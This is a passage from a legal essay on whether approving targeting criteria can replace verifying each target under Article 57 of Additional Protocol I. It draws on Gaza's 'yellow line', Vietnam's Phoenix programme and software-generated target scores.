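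Under the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli forces withdrew to an official boundary called the "yellow line". Shafaq News' *Israeli strikes leave five dead across Gaza* (2026) describes it as an imaginary boundary between the areas Israel controls and those where Palestinians may move. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said that October that troops would fire on any attempt to cross it.

On 17 October 2025, a week into the truce, Israeli troops fired on a vehicle in the Zeitoun district of Gaza City. Gaza's civil defence agency said they had killed eleven members of one family, seven of them children. The military said a suspicious vehicle had crossed the line and kept coming towards troops after warning shots, posing an imminent threat. It was relying on the driver's conduct as well as his position, which is what the law would require. But the line was hard to see. Troops began marking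 it with yellow blocks only after the shooting, and a driver who does not know he has crossed a boundary may not understand the warning shots.

The boundary has also moved. The Times of Israel's *IDF completes Yellow Line barrier in south Gaza* reports that Israel's control has grown from 53 to about 70 per cent of Gaza, on Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's orders, after talks on disarming Hamas stalled. The army has dug a ditch and built an earth bank in the south, and satellite images showed that some sections appeared to lie beyond the original line. *Displaced Gazans take to the streets as Israel keeps bombing them* (2026), in the Tehran Times, an Iranian paper hostile to Israel, cites a claim by the research group Forensic Architecture that within weeks of the truce some markers stood up to 940 metres past the line on Israel's own maps. The military says the barrier is meant to stop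 infiltration and protect its troops and nearby Israeli communities. It describes recent strikes around Khan Younis as a response to gunfire at its soldiers.

Yeni Safak's *At least 19 Palestinians dead, 48 injured in Gaza despite ceasefire* reports that by 26 November 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 1,705 people killed and 6,163 wounded by Israeli attacks since the ceasefire. The ministry counts deaths anywhere in the territory and does not separate fighters from civilians, so the total cannot show how many people were killed because they had crossed the line, or how many of those were doing anything threatening at the time.

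### The Phoenix blacklists

How exact a list of names is depends on how the names are added, although it looks much more exact than a zone because each entry identifies one person.

The Phoenix programme, Phung Hoang in Vietnamese, began in 1968. It pooled what South Vietnam's police, army and militias knew about the "Viet Cong infrastructure", the party officials who collected taxes, found recruits and gathered intelligence for the insurgency. Americans advised the programme and helped pay for it, while South Vietnamese forces made the arrests. The most detailed official defence is *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix* (1973). The CIA wrote it to prepare William Colby, who had overseen the American side, for his Senate confirmation hearings. It was meant to rebut the charge that Phoenix was an assassination programme, so its account of how Phoenix worked in practice is the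 most favourable one available.

The Phoenix programme sorted Communists into three categories. Category A was leading officials, and category B was people in important but not leading positions. Category C was followers, including ordinary guerrillas, people who paid taxes to the Viet Cong, and people who merely lived in areas it controlled. Only A and B counted as infrastructure. So on paper, living in a Viet Cong area was not enough to make someone a target under Phoenix, as it was in the free-fire zones.

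The legal basis for targeting the people on the list was weaker. The CIA argued that officials who secretly gathered military intelligence were spies, and that civilians who took a direct part in the fighting had lost their protection. That may be true of some of them. But the list also covered finance sections and farmers' associations, and a man who collects the rice tax is not taking a direct part in hostilities as lawyers now generally understand the phrase. A government may arrest and try him, but it may not shoot him on sight for doing that job.

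For suspects living among the population, an arrest order required at least three separate reports from different agencies and the signature of a Vietnamese official, usually the province chief. If police had arrested someone without a warrant, an official could issue one afterwards. Readex, drawing on American newspapers of 1969, notes that the informers behind such reports might be settling personal scores, taking bribes or making things up to avoid detention. Requiring three reports gave little protection if one neighbour with a grudge had informed to all three agencies. The Nation's *Reviving Vietnam War Tactics* cites a 1968 Pentagon evaluation that found widespread use of beatings and electric shocks in interrogations, though the CIA said that the programme did not authorise torture.

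South Vietnam also set quotas for each district and province, which the CIA called a "management tool". Officials could meet the quotas by counting defectors, captives or people killed. These are the yearly results in the CIA's briefing, with the share killed calculated from them.

| Year | Defected | Captured | Killed | Killed, as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 2,229 | 11,288 | 2,259 | 14% |
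| 1969 | 4,832 | 8,515 | 6,187 | 32% |
| 1970 | 7,745 | 6,405 | 8,191 | 37% |
| 1971 | 5,621 | 5,012 | 7,057 | 40% |
| 1972 | 1,586 | 2,138 | 2,675 | 42% |

The totals come to 81,740 people, of whom 26,369 died. The share of deaths rose partly because of the counting rules, since from 1970 a captive counted only after a sentence or detention order of at least a year. That rule may itself have done harm, because a district chief short of his quota could count a death at once but a prisoner only if a court or committee cooperated. But official guidance favored captures, and the CIA maintained that most of the dead were killed in combat while troops were attacking defended areas.

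A surviving database of 73,712 suspects, recorded between July 1970 and December 1972, gives some evidence of how much the lists guided operations in the programme's last years. Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, found that clerks had entered 48,074 of the suspects, about two-thirds, only after they had been killed, captured or persuaded to defect. For example, To Van Xiem, a farmers' association official who was on no blacklist, gave himself up in March 1971, and clerks added him four days later as a success. The database records only 6.6 per cent of the suspects entered while still at large as later killed, captured or defected.

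Just over half of the people the programme claimed to have "neutralized" had not previously been on any list. By calculation from Douglass' percentages, they include about 6,100 of the 15,438 dead. These people died in operations, and an official decided only afterwards that they had belonged to the infrastructure, so the programme had not applied a criterion before striking. The label could help fill a quota, and the dead could not dispute it.

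Nobody knows how many of Phoenix's victims were innocent. Kalyvas and Kocher found that nearly 97 per cent of the dead in the database had never been "confirmed" as Viet Cong by three sources or one irrefutable one, and concluded that Phoenix mostly victimised civilians. Douglass traced that result to a conversion error. The original system stored confirmation as a one or a zero, and when archivists moved the file to a modern format, every zero became a "no", including those for the 48,074 people about whom nobody had recorded an answer. The data therefore cannot show that unconfirmed suspects died more often. Nor can they be used to clear the programme, because they contain no usable measure of how often it was right.

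Even when a name on a blacklist was correct, the person still had to be found. Vincent Okamoto, an intelligence officer with Phoenix, remembered this as the central problem in an oral history quoted in Warrior Maven's *The CIA's Counterinsurgency in Vietnam Was Brutal and Effective*. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* judges that the programme helped against the insurgency but did substantial political damage to the United States.

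No treaty forbids a list of named targets. The US Army's field manual of 1956 prohibited assassination and rewards for an enemy "dead or alive", but allowed attacks on individual enemy soldiers and officers. A force may keep a blacklist if someone establishes that each person on it is a lawful target at the time of the attack. It may also mark out a zone on the same condition. Bombarding a town as a single objective is different, because checking what is inside the town does not make the bombardment lawful. Phoenix had a version of the individual check for arrests, which required three reports and a signature. When a man was shot in a raid and entered in the database the following week, the check came after the attack.

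## Whether each target must be verified before an attack

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires verification before an attack. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify that the objectives to be attacked" are military objectives and not civilians or civilian objects. This includes verifying that the target has no special protection, as a hospital has, and that no other rule in the Protocol forbids attacking it. By contrast, clerks in the Phoenix program often decided who a man had been only after a raid had killed him.

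A few words in this provision determine whether a lawyer's general approval of targeting criteria can replace verification of each target or only contribute to it.

### The words of the rule

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Approving targeting criteria is not an act of violence, so the duty to verify applies to each bombing or shooting that follows. Article 57 also opens with a wider duty to take constant care to spare civilians in "military operations". In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006), Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the ICRC writing in a personal capacity, notes that military operations include troop movements and manoeuvres before any combat. He argues against the common view that this opening duty is only a preamble. If he is right, the people who draw up targeting criteria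 may owe civilians some care even before anyone plans a particular attack.

Planners who treat a night's bombing of 200 buildings as a single attack still have to verify all 200, because the verification duty covers the "objectives to be attacked", in the plural. A category such as "command posts of group X" is not one of these objectives, because a bomb has to hit a particular house. When they ratified the Protocol, Britain and several other parties declared that they would assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole and not from its isolated parts. Quéguiner gives the example of a plan to stop an army by destroying every bridge over a river, where the advantage comes only from destroying them all. But these declarations concern proportionality, not verification.

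The plural does not settle whether a group counts as one target or several. An attacker who has verified that a building is an army barracks need not verify each soldier inside, and a column of tanks can reasonably be treated as one objective. A group of people in ordinary clothes is harder to treat this way, since a fighter may be with a civilian relative.

States had the most difficulty with the word "feasible". Britain, Canada and Germany were among the states that declared when ratifying that it means practicable in all the circumstances. During the drafting, some delegations wanted those circumstances to include whatever was relevant to the success of military operations. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol calls this too broad, because commanders could then use the success of an operation to justify neglecting civilians.

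Wolf argues that a check is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as slower operations, more danger to the attacker's own troops, or real targets that escape. He adds that a force may skip an extra check because of these disadvantages only if the attack would satisfy the principle of distinction without it. This limit matters a great deal for criteria because a method that mostly hits civilians remains unlawful even if a better one would be slow or expensive.

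The duty also varies with a force's equipment, so it requires more of the United States than of a militia with binoculars. Quéguiner writes that no force has to possess sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but that each must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes another limit, that a force should not be able to use lack of time as an excuse for inadequate checks if it chose a fast, AI-enabled way of attacking that left little time for them. This seems right where the speed only serves to hit more targets. It is harder to apply to an opening assault, where striking many air defences at once may protect the aircrews who follow. Speed has military value there, and Wolf's comparison would have to include it. Even so, a commander who could have verified a fixed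 building in the weeks before the assault cannot use the rush on the day as an excuse.

Verifying a target requires more than suspicion but less than certainty. Quéguiner says the duty is not an obligation of result, so a careful attacker who turns out to be wrong has not necessarily broken it. But the commander must be convinced, on all the information available, that the target is military, and must get more information if in doubt. The ICRC's commentary calls for "a serious check of its accuracy" when staff evaluate the information. An officer who copies "Revolutionary Guard facility" from a database onto a target list has not made such a check.

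Quéguiner gives an example of failure from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US forces tried to kill Iraqi leaders by tracing their satellite phones and attacking buildings where they thought a leader was present. He objects that a phone's position does not establish who is holding it. He argues that an attack aimed at a particular person requires definite knowledge of the person's name and function. Human Rights Watch's 2003 report on the invasion, which he draws on, found that all fifty acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders missed their intended targets. The legal category was probably sound in each case, since many of those men were military commanders, but US forces failed to identify the buildings where members of that category were present.

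The ICRC's study of customary law states the same duty but places it on "each party to the conflict" rather than on those who plan or decide. The United States accepts a customary duty to take feasible precautions, though it has criticised the study. The July 2023 edition of its Law of War Manual dropped the Pentagon's earlier view that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. In the passage Schmitt quotes, the presumption is the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgement on the information available at the time. None of these texts exempts a target because it belongs to an approved type.

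### Whether the duty covers every stage

Commentators usually illustrate verification with a question of legal qualification, such as whether a particular bridge is a military objective. On a narrow view, answering that question carefully is enough to verify the target. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage of his model, down to identification.

Wolf imagines a factory that staff have studied thoroughly and correctly judged to be a military objective. To protect the pilots, the commander orders them to bomb from a great height, where they cannot tell it from similar factories nearby, and they hit a civilian one. If verification covered only the legal question, the commander would have complied, even though careless identification made the staff's study useless. Wolf concludes that a rule meant to keep civilians from becoming targets by mistake has to apply at every stage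 where such a mistake can occur. He also cites a committee that advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on NATO's 1999 bombing. In its view, commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets during operations.

The argument is convincing for identification, which happens shortly before an attack and concerns a particular object, but less so for the earliest stages. An engineer who chooses the features by which software will recognise a rocket launcher may do so in peacetime, years before anyone plans an attack, and can hardly be said to be verifying an "objective to be attacked". But the commander who later uses the software is planning an attack, and must then ask whether the features suit that war. The Patriot battery's criteria, written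 without Iraq in mind, did not suit the war there.

Wolf's argument implies that a lawyer who approves a list of features is helping with verification, and so has to ask how well those features identify lawful targets. It also implies that the approval cannot complete verification, because later stages introduce further mistakes.

### Three readings

Suppose that everyone accepts this much. There is still a dispute about what must happen to each target between the approval of the criteria and the strike. One reading requires a human check on every target. It rests on these premises:

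1. Each objective to be attacked needs verification, and verifying its type is not enough.
2. The duty falls on people, namely those who plan or decide upon the attack.
3. A person verifies something by examining the evidence for it, and someone who merely accepts an output has examined nothing.

Before each attack, someone must therefore have examined evidence about that target. That person can be an analyst and need not be the commander or a lawyer.

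The argument depends on its third premise, and the best reason to accept that premise is that many targeting facts need interpretation. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch, and an observer has to consider what farmers do there and when. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that an operator who cannot test an AI system's output applies the law to a representation of the situation, which may be wrong in ways the screen does not show.

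Yet the premise that accepting an instrument's output is never verification may be too broad, because it would mean that much ordinary warfare was unlawful before anyone used AI. A sailor who fires on a ship beyond the horizon relies on radar, and a commander relies on informants he has never met. Quéguiner accepts that planners will usually work from indirect information and cannot be expected to know the target personally. The presence of a human also guarantees little, since the Patriot crew looked at their screen and still made a mistake.

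A looser reading still requires that every target be verified and that people answer for it, but it allows any adequate means, such as a patrol, a satellite, an informant or a machine. Sari's view of autonomous weapons, that machines can do some of the verifying, fits this reading. The best argument for it is that the rule exists to protect civilians. If a sensor can tell a tank from a bus at night better than a tired corporal can, requiring the corporal to do it would lead to more civilian deaths. Wolf also sees no intrinsic reason why a method that uses AI must flag more civilians than one that doesn't.

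The objection is that nobody can tell from a single case whether the means was adequate, because that takes testing under conditions like those of the war in question. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are fielding AI systems before they can test them reliably, and that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another. Also, if the same software proposes a target and then confirms it using the same data, it will repeat any mistake. These problems limit what forces can claim for their current systems, but they do not show that the reading is wrong, since a well-tested sensor could overcome this objection.

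Under the most permissive reading, a force must verify its targeting method and check samples of the results, rather than verify every target. Supporters can argue that the law requires only feasible effort, that properly examining every target in a large campaign may not be feasible, and that improving the method protects more people than spreading the same effort thinly over individual cases. They would conclude that a force that does this and corrects the faults it finds has done everything feasible.

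Checking a sample carefully can leave fewer wrong targets than checking every target briefly. Suppose a team has 100 working hours and 600 proposed targets, of which 60 are wrong. It could spend ten minutes on each target. If a check that short catches one error in six, 50 wrong targets remain. Or the team could spend two hours on each of 50 randomly chosen targets and expect to find about five errors. If those errors mostly come from one feature, and dropping that feature from the criteria halves the error rate, about 27 wrong targets would remain among the 550 outside the sample.

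The committee on the NATO bombing offers some legal support. It thought that judging whether an attacker had made adequate efforts should not necessarily mean focusing on a single incident. It also thought that if precautions had worked in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures did not necessarily make them inadequate.

But the committee was considering precautions that had also been applied in the cases where they failed. It did not suggest that an attacker may leave most targets unchecked. In the invented example, the 550 buildings outside the sample are all "objectives to be attacked", and nobody has verified them. The commander knows that about two dozen are probably civilian, but not which ones. Even that number is uncertain, because five errors in a sample of 50 are compatible with a true error rate of anywhere from about 3 to 22 per cent.

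The wording best fits the adequate check, because it requires verification of each objective but does not prescribe who or what performs it. Checking the method is a separate precaution. Among the precautions open to a force that sorts people by proxy features, Wolf puts first establishing the method's rate of false positives (civilians it wrongly flags). So a force may have to check a sample of the method's results as well as look at each target. If time is short, the commander may decide after seeing the sample to attack fewer targets and look at them properly. The comparison of ten minutes with two hours leaves out this option.

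Quéguiner does allow for criteria when targets appear suddenly, but to speed up the examination of a target, not to replace it. He writes that staff will have no time for complicated procedures and will have to make an accelerated analysis "on the basis of predetermined criteria", though these quick procedures must still leave room for practical precautions. He cites claims that in Iraq in 2003 the assessment of civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets and badly for emerging ones.

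### Judging conduct and checking membership

Critics of criteria-level approval often say that each person must be judged individually. Defenders answer that soldiers may attack an enemy because of his status, whatever he is doing. The two sides are frequently talking about different demands. One is to judge from a person's conduct whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities now, and the other is to check whether he belongs to the class that the lawyer cleared.

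A soldier in a state's armed forces can be a lawful target even while asleep or eating, whereas a civilian may be attacked only because of his conduct. In wars against armed groups, the ICRC distinguishes fighters from civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. Under its 2009 guidance, someone is a member of an armed group for targeting purposes only if his continuing function is to fight. On that view, checking membership means finding out what a person regularly does, which involves much of the same judgement about conduct that is needed for civilians.

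Approving a class of people as targets in advance can remove the need to judge each member's conduct, but it makes checking membership more important, because membership is then the only thing that separates a lawful killing from an unlawful one. The most common mistake in this area is to infer that nobody needs to check who a person is because his conduct is irrelevant.

Suppose that in a war between states, a lawyer has approved members of state Y's armed forces as targets, and a column of soldiers in Y's uniform is marching along a road. Nobody needs to find out what each soldier has done. A person or a good enough sensor has to see that these are Y's soldiers and look for medical staff and signs of surrender, which may take seconds with a decent camera. The human check and the adequate check both succeed easily. The method check alone would allow an attack on a column that nobody had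 looked at, because columns on this road had nearly always been military. That would endanger refugees if they also used the road.

Suppose ten men with rifles are walking through a farming area during a war against group X, whose fighters wear ordinary clothes. An observer can confirm that there are ten, that they are adults and that they are armed. This verifies that they fit the pattern but not that they are fighters, since they may be guarding livestock or belong to a village militia that fights against group X. To check whether the men belong to group X, the observer needs evidence that connects them with it, such as their departure from a known camp or a call from one of them to the group's commander. Attacking them as direct participants requires seeing what they are doing and, strictly speaking, what each man is doing.

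Men on foot are usually easy to follow, so watching them for another hour is often feasible, and when it is, the law requires it. If they open fire on a patrol, there is no time to keep watching, but their conduct is now visible. The hardest case is when the men have done nothing yet but are about to disappear into a village. A lawyer's approval of "armed groups moving at night" months earlier does not settle whether they can be attacked.

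The third case is a man whom software has flagged from phone records and nobody has observed. There is no conduct to judge, so a strike on him must rest on membership, and the evidence for membership is a score. A human check fails if the human sees only the score. The operator learns almost nothing about whether he is a fighter by checking that he is male, which is the check +972's sources described for Lavender. The adequate check might succeed in principle if the force had measured how often people with such scores turned out to be fighters in that population at that time, and the rate was very high. The force would still have to establish that the person in the building is the person with the score. The method check allows the strike on the score alone, and its weakness matters most here because no later check would correct a wrong entry.

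In a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court considered whether people could be attacked because of the class they belonged to or only because of their conduct. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel had asked it to stop the policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. The government argued that such people were unlawful combatants, a third category besides combatants and civilians, whose members it could attack at any time. Aharon Barak, the court's retired president, wrote the leading opinion and declined to recognise that category. He held that militants were civilians who lost protection for such time as they took a direct part in hostilities. He read "for such time" broadly, so that a man who has joined a terrorist organisation and takes part in a chain of attacks does not regain protection by resting between them.

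The court set four conditions for an attack:

1. The army needs well-founded and thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activity, and it carries a heavy burden of proof.
2. It may not attack him if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest, without too much risk to its soldiers.
3. After the attack, there must be a thorough and independent investigation of whether the identification was accurate and of the circumstances, with compensation for innocent victims in suitable cases.
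4. Expected harm to civilians nearby must pass the proportionality test.

The first condition requires both kinds of check, on who the man is (identity) and on what he does (activity). The court held that "the legality of each individual such act" had to be determined under customary law, and it neither banned nor approved the policy. No court has rejected criteria-only approval more clearly, but the ruling binds only Israel and concerned planned attacks on individuals, where there is usually time to check. The second and third conditions also go beyond the text of Article 57. The investigation comes close to what supporters of a method check want, since it shows how often the identifications are right, but the court required it in every case and in addition to verification beforehand.

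### Doubt and the duty to stop

Some duties arise only when a particular target is in view, so approving criteria beforehand cannot discharge them. One is the duty to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. A lawyer can advise that armed members of group X are lawful targets, but cannot know in advance whether an observer will doubt that a certain man is a member. The lawyer can tell the observer what to do if in doubt. The 2003 Iraq card, for example, instructed soldiers without positive identification to consult the next commander.

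The amount of doubt needed to trigger the presumption of civilian status is unsettled. Under the ICRC's commentary, planners should seek more information even when the doubt is slight. Britain declared on ratifying that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. Under the US manual, information that "indicates" a military objective can displace the presumption, but the manual's example covers only a case with no information at all. An observer who sees a rifle, or an operator who sees a high score, has some information, so whether the presumption still applies depends largely on whether weak evidence counts as an indication.

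The ICTY dealt with the same problem in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops sniped at and shelled civilians during the siege of Sarajevo. In its 2003 judgment, the trial chamber held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information he has, that the person is a combatant. It listed clothing, activity, age and sex among the factors that may help to decide whether someone is a combatant. To convict, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed that the individual attacked was a combatant. The chamber used a similar standard for proportionality, asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

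The test concerns belief about an individual, and a rule that someone else approved is only part of the information behind that belief. A sniper ordered to shoot anyone past a certain street, who sees a woman carrying water there, cannot reasonably believe that she is a combatant just because she is past that street. Whether an operator could reasonably rely on a score would depend on what he knew about the system. If he knew that it was often wrong and approved the target anyway, his belief looks unreasonable. If his superiors had told him that it was almost never wrong, he might escape conviction and the force might still have breached Article 57, because Galić sets a criminal standard, which gives the accused the benefit of the doubt, whereas Article 57 gives it to the person targeted.

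The other duty, under Article 57(2)(b), is to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The provision does not say who bears this duty. Quéguiner reads it as a personal obligation on all members of the armed forces, especially those carrying out the attack, because they may see what the planners could not. If an aircrew sent to bomb a command centre sees a red cross on the roof, it must suspend the attack, report back and ask for confirmation, and it may not bomb without that confirmation. He concludes that instructions issued before an attack "can never be definite", which applies at least as strongly to criteria issued months before.

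Quéguiner describes two examples from NATO's 1999 campaign. In one, a pilot who had already released his weapon at a radar site noticed a church close by and steered the bomb into the woods. In the other, on 14 April, NATO was attacking what it took for a military convoy in Kosovo when planners began to have doubts, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the attacks for more than twenty minutes and sent in a slower aircraft, which reported civilian vehicles in the convoy. NATO then called off the operation, but the attacks had already killed some 70 people, most or all of them refugees. Quéguiner credits the planners for acting on their doubts, but adds that they may still be liable because they should have had those doubts before the first bombs were dropped.

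"Military convoy" was a lawful target category throughout that afternoon. The decision changed because the vehicles on the road were compared with what someone knew about how the Yugoslav army travelled, and then examined more closely. Where software applies the criteria, the duty to cancel can operate only if a person or a sensor is still observing the target and can still reach the weapon. If a force removes both the observation and the link to the weapon, a mistake is very unlikely to become apparent in time.

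## Who "plans or decides upon" an attack

The verification duty in Article 57(2)(a) falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people are fairly easy to identify when staff prepare one file for one commander. They are harder to identify when a force approves criteria and software applies them, because the people who shape a strike may work months apart and never meet.

Take an invented strike in the war against group X. Six people had a part in it.

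| Person | What they did | What they knew about the building |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | In February, advised that command posts of group X are lawful targets | Nothing |
| Engineer | In April, chose the features by which software recognises a command post, giving most weight to visits by known commanders' phones | Nothing |
| Staff officer | In June, set the score threshold at 80 out of 100 | Nothing |
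| Analyst | In October, accepted the software's output | Its address, its score of 84 and a satellite image |
| Commander | Approved the strike that evening | A one-page summary calling it a command post |
| Aircrew | Dropped the bomb | Its coordinates and a view of the roof |

The building was a phone-repair shop with a family living upstairs. Group X's commanders took their phones there.

The commander decided upon the attack, so Article 57(2)(a) binds him. He may rely on what others tell him, but Quéguiner writes that people in his position are responsible for a wrong decision made through incompetence, negligence or bad faith, even if the intelligence was reliable. Here the intelligence was unreliable, and his responsibility depends largely on whether he should have asked what a score of 84 meant.

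The clause probably covers the analyst too. Quéguiner describes a chain in which each link has its own level of liability, and he includes intelligence services that supply unreliable information. Someone who only recorded a phone's position could argue that he supplied a fact and planned nothing. That defence is weaker for an analyst whose acceptance put the building on a target list.

The crew carried out an attack that others had chosen, and the words "plan or decide upon" do not naturally cover that. But a crew that is patrolling for rocket launchers, picks out a lorry and fires has decided upon an attack, whatever its members' rank.

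The engineer is the least likely to fall within the clause, because he may work for a company and have no say in where the software is used. The lawyer and the staff officer are less clear cases, because both made decisions about a war already under way, but not about this building.

The state remains responsible however the words "plan or decide upon" are interpreted. Article 91 of the Protocol makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and the customary duty to verify also falls on the party. The interpretation affects which individuals must do the checking and who might stand trial if nobody does.

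### How far down the ranks the duty goes

*The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions* (Gaudreau, 2003) reports that delegations at the conference that drafted the Protocol were sharply divided over what to demand of military commanders. Many worried that Article 57 was imprecisely worded, because Article 85 makes some wilful violations grave breaches, which states must prosecute. Delegates who wanted tighter wording argued that a person should be able to know when he is committing such a crime.

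Switzerland feared that the phrase would burden junior officers with responsibilities that normally belonged to senior ones. When it ratified the Protocol in 1982, it declared that Article 57(2) bound only "battalion or group commanders and higher echelons". A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, and the captains and lieutenants under its commander would have had no duties under that paragraph. Gaudreau cites Maurice Aubert, who considered the reservation fully justified, but she feared that it greatly reduced the range of people whom the article was meant to bind. No other party objected to it, though she warns that silence does not prove that a reservation is compatible with a treaty.

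The ICRC's commentary supports her reading. It records that a very large majority of delegations wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat, where even junior commanders may have to make very serious decisions about civilians. It concludes that the high command must train people of low rank to act correctly. Switzerland withdrew its reservation on 17 June 2005 (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions*, 2005).

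The Swiss limit would have worked badly with criteria-level approval. If a colonel had authorised a captain to strike any artillery in open country, only the colonel would have had a duty to verify the targets, even though only the captain would have looked at each gun.

The duty in Article 57(2)(b) to stop a mistaken attack extends to the crew. Quéguiner admits that the clause may look redundant, but he thinks it is useful because the people who plan attacks in modern war are often not those who carry them out, and the clause confirms that the same standard applies at every level.

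But the crew's duty is less demanding. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to find out what the target is, while the crew must stop if a mistake "becomes apparent". A crew that sees children at the window of the phone shop has to break off the attack, but the wording of the clause alone does not require it to look for them.

Britain's declaration on how to judge commanders' decisions covers everyone responsible for "planning, deciding upon, or executing attacks". It does not add the crew to Article 57(2)(a), but it implies that crews also make decisions that somebody may later have to judge. The US Law of War Manual refers to persons who plan, authorise or make other decisions in conducting attacks. "Authorise" would fit an officer who signs a standing permission better than "decide upon" does. But the US wording still ties the decision to the conduct of attacks,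 which leaves unclear whether it covers someone who writes a rule long before any attack.

### Whether writing criteria is planning an attack

The staff officer who set the threshold in June arguably planned the October attack, even though she had no building in mind. If "plan" covered only the final choice of a target, it would add little to "decide upon". The text does not require the planner to know an address or to act shortly before the bombing. Armed forces treat the choice of target types as part of the targeting cycle. Blanchard and Bruun note that a decision to use force can originate in the cycle's earliest phases, when staff set objectives and develop targets.

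The rule's purpose arguably also supports applying it to the person who sets a threshold, because that person can endanger more civilians than any single analyst. If Article 57(2)(a) applied only to the people at the end of the process, a force could reduce its obligations by making the important choices earlier.

On the other hand, the paragraph applies only "with respect to attacks", and in June there was no objective to verify. It seems odd to impose a duty on someone who cannot perform it. The drafters also dealt separately with preparation for combat in Article 57(1), so the officer would still owe civilians constant care if she fell outside the second paragraph. The delegates' worry about criminal law applies here too, since a wide reading of "plan" could expose her to prosecution over strikes that other people carried out years later.

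The wide reading is better when the rule leaves little for anyone to decide afterwards. A lawyer who approves "command posts of group X" leaves others to decide almost everything, including which buildings are command posts and how much evidence is enough. An officer who orders staff to nominate every building that scores 80 or more has settled both questions. She has in effect chosen the buildings, though she does not yet know their addresses. But if analysts examine each building properly and reject many, her threshold is closer to an instruction about where to look first.

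Calling her a planner could also mean that the threshold has to be rechecked over time. Quéguiner, citing the jurist Jorge Urbina, writes that when time has passed between the planning and the attack, there is an obligation to update the information in case the target has changed. If that applies to thresholds, someone has to check in October whether a number chosen in June still separates command posts from shops. Group X may have learned to leave its phones at home, for instance, so that the only phones still carried into buildings belong to people who aren't hiding. Blanchard and Bruun raise a similar problem with autonomous weapons. Users make their legal assessments before activating the weapons, and those assessments can become obsolete over a long period or in a place that keeps changing.

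### The single attack and the campaign

The dispute over planning is partly about what counts as one attack. The campaign group Article 36 has long called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The duties to verify targets, weigh civilian harm and stop when necessary apply to each "attack", so the number of attacks determines how many times a person has to think about them. If a force may call six months of bombing one attack, one careful meeting at the start could satisfy the law for all of it.

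Guyot and Moyes raise the same concern about software that recommends targets. They argue that, like autonomous weapons, it threatens legal frameworks "based around moments of morally engaged human decision-making". On this view, the February advice and the June threshold cannot replace a decision in October, even if people thought hard about them, because neither was a decision about the shop.

The reply is that commanders plan campaigns as wholes and could not sensibly do otherwise. Britain and nine other states have already declared that they measure military advantage from the attack as a whole, and Gaudreau accepts this for a concerted attack on many points. Under the ICRC's commentary, the advantage must still be military, concrete and direct, so an attacker may not count the hope that suffering will make the enemy surrender.

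Some lawyers go further and conclude that in a coordinated operation the individual tank driver or pilot cannot weigh advantage against harm and must assume that the planners did so. They add that criminal responsibility would then rest only on those who gave the orders. Quéguiner responds with the example of a tank driver who is about to fire on a bridge when he notices that fleeing civilians have taken refuge under it. The driver may not know how important the bridge is to the campaign, but he knows about the civilians, and the planners may not. Quéguiner says the driver must at least suspend the attack to let them leave, or ask for confirmation of his orders.

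The two sides are closer than they seem, because the judgement depends on both the campaign and the place. Someone must know the plan to assess the bridge's military value, and must see the bridge or receive fresh information about it to know who is under it. A lawyer or staff officer who approves criteria months ahead may know the plan very well. That knowledge helps them assess the value of command posts in general, but it doesn't help them assess the phone shop.

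### Why the lawyer advises and the commander decides

There are good reasons why Article 82 makes the lawyer only an adviser. The judgements that Article 57 requires are partly military, and a lawyer has no special knowledge of whether destroying a command post tonight would help or how much risk another reconnaissance flight would bring. The commander can also act on these judgements by ordering the flight, delaying the strike or choosing a smaller bomb.

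Responsibility is the other reason for leaving the decision to commanders rather than lawyers. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I make commanders responsible for preventing breaches by the people under them. If lawyers took the decisions, a commander could blame someone who had no control over the troops. A lawyer who had decided on a strike would also have a reason to defend it afterwards, which would make their later advice worse.

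On a strict reading, Article 57(2)(a) does not bind the lawyer in the example, who neither planned nor decided anything. The answer might differ for a lawyer who sits on a targeting board and whose objection in practice removes a target from the list, since that person contributes much more to the plan than someone who gave general advice in February.

The arrangement depends on the commander knowing what the advice covered. If the summary he reads in October includes the words "legally cleared", he may think the lawyer cleared the shop, when the lawyer had cleared only a category. A careful lawyer would have written down what the advice left open, such as how much evidence makes a building a command post.

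### Rules without targets and targets without reasons

If the narrow answers are all correct, none of the lawyer, the engineer and the staff officer planned an attack, because the lawyer gave advice, the engineer built a tool and the staff officer made a general rule. The crew then only had to stop the attack if a mistake became apparent. That leaves the whole duty to verify the target with the analyst and the commander, who know the least about why the software picked the building.

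Suppose the staff officer had seen a test in which nine out of ten buildings scoring over 80 were command posts. She accepted the one-in-ten error rate because an analyst would look at every building. The analyst saw a score of 84 and assumed that whoever had set the threshold had decided that was enough. Each reasonably relied on the other as the safeguard.

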